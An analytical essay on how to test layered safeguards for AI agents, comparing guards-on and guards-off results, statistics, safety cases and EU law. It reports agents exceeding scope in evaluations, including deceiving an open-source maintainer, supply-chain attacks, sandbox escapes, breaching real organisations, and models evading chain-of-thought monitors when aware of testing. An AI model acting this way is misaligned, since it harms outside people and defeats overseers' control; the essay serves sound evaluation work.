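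In another experiment in the study, prompt rules cut the average risk score by about half, but the attacks came through documents and tried to insert unrelated links or text into the report. That experiment can't supply the missing evidence, because the same rules might have a different effect on harmful requests from a user.

Kachuee and colleagues' results don't settle this question either. Attacks succeeded less often with all the guards on than with only those inside each agent, but testing whether the gains multiply would also require the attack success rate with only the additional guards on.

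### A test of whether gains multiply

A suitable experiment would run a current agent with no guards, with guard A only, with guard B only, and with both. Each guard would work reasonably well alone, such as a scanner that checks documents for injected instructions and a classifier that checks tool calls. The researchers would then compare the measured rate with both guards to A₁A₂/A₀.

Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of unguarded runs, and each guard alone halves the rate to 10%. Multiplying the two reductions gives a predicted rate of 5% with both guards. If the true rate with both were 7.5%, researchers would need about 1,900 runs per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ghosh and colleagues had 2,200 attacks, so testing each of their layers separately on the same requests could come close to settling the question for their agent.

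As in the control-room replication, the researchers would need both fixed and adaptive attacks. Here the adaptive attack should also start from the same point in each configuration. It would test whether an attacker can find weaknesses that the guards share. Repeating the unguarded runs would measure how much the results vary by chance, as the control did for Vicuna.

As a further check, the researchers could use the logs of the unguarded runs to test both guards on every prohibited action the agent proposed, then calculate the correlation between the guards' misses. If that correlation predicted the result with both guards on, developers could estimate a pair's effect from a static test on the agent's own attempts. If it didn't, the likely reasons would include retries and one guard changing the other's input.

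Legitimate tasks should also run in all four configurations, since false refusals may increase even when attack success follows the multiplication rule. For a system with seven guards, testing every combination would take 128 configurations. Testing the system with no guards, with all seven, with each guard alone and with each guard removed in turn from the full set would take 16. These tests would show which guards make a difference in the complete system, but not every interaction between pairs.

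Very low failure rates are difficult to verify. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two guards jointly miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 representative attempts with no joint miss. Those attempts would test the pair directly, so the developer would no longer need to calculate its miss rate from separate results.

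## Which configuration should support a decision to release?

A developer can rarely prove that its guards almost never fail, but it still has to decide whether to release the product. Its test results can look very different with the guards on, which is how customers will use the product, and with them off, which shows what could happen if the guards fail.

Developers of frontier models use both configurations, usually in sequence. In the system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the tests it ran before release, OpenAI first rated the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, then described safeguards intended to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the test ran without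 production safeguards and that the widely released version refuses to write such attacks. The score is a reason to add guards to the product, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

### What each result can support

A guards-off test is the best support for a claim that an agent can't do something. If the agent fails at a dangerous task with its guards off, even with a good harness and a generous budget, the developer doesn't need guards to prevent that harm. If the agent succeeds, the developer may still be able to release it, but safety then depends on the guards.

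A guards-on test supports a claim about the product, and a bad result counts directly against release. A good result is weaker evidence, because a more persistent tester might have got a different one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government evaluator, tested the company's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, for security flaws in July 2025. CAISI found two, but at first thought the product's defences made them useless to an attacker. After further work, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time.

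The two rates can be combined. If guards fail or are absent in a share q of runs, then:

overall effect rate = (1 − q) × rate with guards + q × rate without guards

Suppose a prohibited action takes effect in 0.1% of runs with guards and 20% of runs without them, and the guards are absent in 1% of runs. The overall rate is then about 0.3%, and about two-thirds of these cases come from runs without guards. Testing the system with and without guards doesn't measure how often the guards are absent, which depends on outages, users' settings and how hard attackers try to disable the guards.

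The unguarded rate in this formula has to come from the product's own environment. If a classifier fails, for example, a £500 limit on the agent's bank credential still applies. A test that switches off the classifier and also removes the limit measures a more dangerous system than the product would be with a broken classifier.

Some products have weaker guards by design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use, and its guards block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In Mythos, some of those guards are relaxed for vetted users. A test of Fable with its guards on can't justify giving those users access to Mythos.

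### Out-of-scope attacks in a simulation

In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release, with its cyber classifiers off. The agent worked on a simulated security test, and the researchers looked for attacks on software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

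Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. If both models had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

The 29.2% isn't a rate for the public product, because the test left out the classifiers OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. That summary may have made the permitted routes look hopeless. The people in the test were also simulated, so an attack could count as complete after a simulated reviewer approved malicious code that a real reviewer might have rejected.

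The simulation also left out a human who could refuse permission. Astra often asked before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human refusal might have lowered Astra's rate but would not have changed Sol's, so the gap between the two models could be smaller in a product that includes human approval.

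According to UK AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and acted differently. This could have raised the rate, if Astra treated the targets as fake, or lowered it, if signs of a test made Astra behave better. Even when clearer instructions limited the scope to the listed local parts of the environment, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

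A different test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. It adds that better behaviour in these tasks doesn't establish that Astra will stay within its scope everywhere.

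Both findings can be true. On ordinary coding work, both models were flagged for serious misconduct fewer than 0.15 times per 100 tasks, and Astra was flagged less often than Sol. In a difficult security exercise, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's figure is more useful to a company that wants an agent for routine coding, and UK AISI's to one that wants an agent to test its network security.

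### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve challenges in simulated networks. In 10 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who rejected it. The investigation found no resulting harm.

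UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It does this to measure the most a model can do. The public could not buy the models in that configuration.

It would also be wrong to report the result as "agents misbehaved in 8% of runs". That figure averages over seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
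|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even 21% is uncertain as a rate for Mythos 5, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. However, agents also went beyond the scope in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

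According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. UK AISI intended to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but it acknowledges that it hadn't specifically told agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no classifiers. That configuration made the actions possible, but it doesn't fully explain them, because agents on five other models took no such actions in 44 runs. If each of those runs had carried Mythos 5's 21% risk, seeing no such actions would have been extremely unlikely. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent, and the other models may simply have been less capable, but the result is still evidence about the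 agent as well as its environment.

### The permissions of the test environment

A single permission, such as internet access, can matter a great deal. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's summary, the cause was a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet.

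If the environment had been closed, the same agent with the same guards could have sent the same commands, but they would have reached only simulated targets. The attempt rate would have been the same, and the effect rate on real organisations would have been zero. The permissions are part of the assembled system, so a tester has to check them as carefully as the guards. An agent told that it is in an exercise may have good reason to believe that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, so the breaches alone don't show that it meant to attack real organisations.

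These incidents affected Anthropic's assessment of its next model. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, but it still released the model.

UK AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access in its environments, and it is adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. In July, its general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards.

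A permission set by mistake also affected UK AISI's most recent guards-off test, published in December 2026. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router error let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. All runs took place with the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

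Zero Energy measured capability rather than a tendency to break rules, because taking over the network was the assigned task. It supports the claim that, without safeguards, these models could do serious damage in a criminal's hands. It doesn't show that a criminal could do the same with the public product, since the models' safeguards were off. It also doesn't show that real networks would fall as easily, because the simulated company had no security staff responding to the attack and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

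### Published pairs, with and without safeguards

None of the UK tests included a matching run with the classifiers on, so they can't show how much the classifiers would have helped. Measuring that requires running the same attacks in both configurations. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares prompt injection results with and without safeguards for an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

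Some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 98% of the time, yet more than a fifth of the attacks still hadn't succeeded after 200 attempts. A customer whose work resembles the scenarios that were easier to attack faces a higher risk than the average implies.

The drop from 78.6% to 57.1% may be weak evidence that the safeguards help, because the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios, the smallest number that would produce both percentages. In that case, 11 scenarios were breached without safeguards and eight with them, a difference of only three. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. With several times as many scenarios, the same percentages would be much stronger evidence.

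The type of task made a larger difference than the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts with no safeguards. A single attack success rate for the model would therefore mean little, whichever safeguards were on.

We may learn even less about guards from pairs of this kind when the models are newer, because few attacks succeed without guards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that one of 148 attacks on browser tasks succeeded against the model without safeguards, so even a perfect guard could have stopped only one more attack. Trajectory Labs' test of Codex is more informative about a guard because many more attacks succeeded without it, but Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test. The Mythos Preview card also compares 14 models on another prompt-injection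 benchmark, where attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini models up to 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts. That figure also comes from a competitor, and without a matching guarded result, we can't tell what Google's guards contribute.

### Carrying a result from one configuration to another

A developer that has tested only one configuration may infer how another would behave. In June 2026 Anthropic reported agent safety results for Mythos 5 and applied them "by extension" to Fable 5, which has more safeguards. This inference is reasonable if the extra guards can only block harmful actions, but guards can have other effects.

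In Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, an older model answers when the classifiers block a request, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A test of Fable 5.2 with its guards on is therefore partly a test of these older models, which a result for Mythos 5.2 wouldn't cover.

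In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says that its safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could reflect fewer false refusals, more missed attacks or a change in what users asked. An outsider would need both versions' rates of missed attacks and false refusals on the same requests to tell which.

The label on a configuration can also be unclear. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models helpfully states which of the two models each section tested, but it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Someone comparing it with Fable 5.1 would need to know which description fits each test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is clearer. It reports that its tests of malicious coding and computer use ran without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies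 in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. That result helps in estimating how many such requests the guards must stop, but it isn't the product's refusal rate.

The model may also change between testing and release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the evaluation organisation METR received an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version gives a cautious estimate of what the released model can do, but it may mislead about what that model tends to do. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* records that OpenAI adjusted when GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. Refusal rates measured before that change describe a system that OpenAI didn't release.

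### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI has published work on several kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to attack computer networks, and supports the claim with tests with the guards off. After the Zero Energy result, a developer could hardly make this argument about cyberattacks by GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer would have to argue that the safeguards are good enough, which requires tests with the guards on.

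For a model like Astra, that argument has to cover both misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI set out both risks in September 2026, for development as well as deployment. A classifier that rejects criminals' requests may not stop an agent that exceeds its scope while working on a legitimate task.

OpenAI treats alignment training as its main protection against unauthorised action by the model, and adds monitoring. UK AISI suggests that sandboxing may be needed too. Each protection needs a different test. A developer can test alignment training by measuring how often the agent attempts prohibited actions when nothing stops it. To test sandboxing, the developer has to find out whether an agent that persistently tries to escape the environment can do so with the permissions it will actually have. To test monitoring, the developer has to measure how often the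 monitor misses the agent's own attempts and how long it takes anyone to respond, because an alarm raised after a payment has left the account is of limited use.

To measure how often containment would be needed, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The agent improved greatly, but the results don't show whether a production sandbox would have held in the remaining cases.

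Testing itself may also explain part of the improvement. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the evidence for alignment training is weaker, and a decision to release would have to rely more on containment and monitoring.

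Some monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade these monitors when tests instructed them to. Its card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and greater success at evading the monitors in some tests. A model that can recognise a test and hide its reasoning could make alignment training look effective and also escape the monitor. A safety case that multiplied the failure rates of the training and the monitor would then underestimate the risk, just as it would for two guards with the same blind spots.

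### Models and systems in EU law

The EU AI Act (2024) also distinguishes models from systems. Under its recitals, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The model's provider has most of the duties for it under the Act. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

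Legal duties for the assembled product depend mainly on how it is used. Once the rules for high-risk systems start to apply, providers of these systems will have to test them and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Organisations that use them will have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the systems. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but an agent that pays a plumber's invoice probably doesn't, although its mistakes could be expensive.

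Suppose a small firm builds that invoice agent on Anthropic's model. Anthropic has to evaluate the model and maintains a compliance framework for doing so. The small firm chooses the tools, the bank credential and any extra guards, so only the firm can test the complete product. If the product isn't high-risk, the Act's testing requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it, and Anthropic's evaluation of the model can't replace a test of the complete product.

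### Disclosures that would make configurations comparable

Developers could make their results much easier to compare without revealing how attacks work. OpenAI's playbook already asks outside evaluators to name the model, tools, harness and safeguards. Developers could do the same for each result. They could also list the exact model version, any model that takes over after a block, the networks the agent could reach, and whether a person, a script or nobody answered the agent's requests for permission.

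Evaluators would report the number of cases and how many times they ran each one, and would count what the agent attempted separately from what took effect. For example, a result from UK AISI's simulation might show how often Astra proposed an attack, how often it asked permission and how often it went ahead. Evaluators would also run legitimate tasks in the same configurations, so readers could see how much useful work the guards prevented.

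Paired counts would be the most useful results for developers to publish. These show how many scenarios were breached in both configurations, in neither, only without safeguards and only with them. If Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 did use 14 scenarios, the fall from 11 breaches to eight could mean that the safeguards prevented three breaches and caused none, or that they prevented six and three new ones appeared, through chance or because the safeguards changed what the agent did. The two percentages are the same in both cases, but the paired counts would differ.
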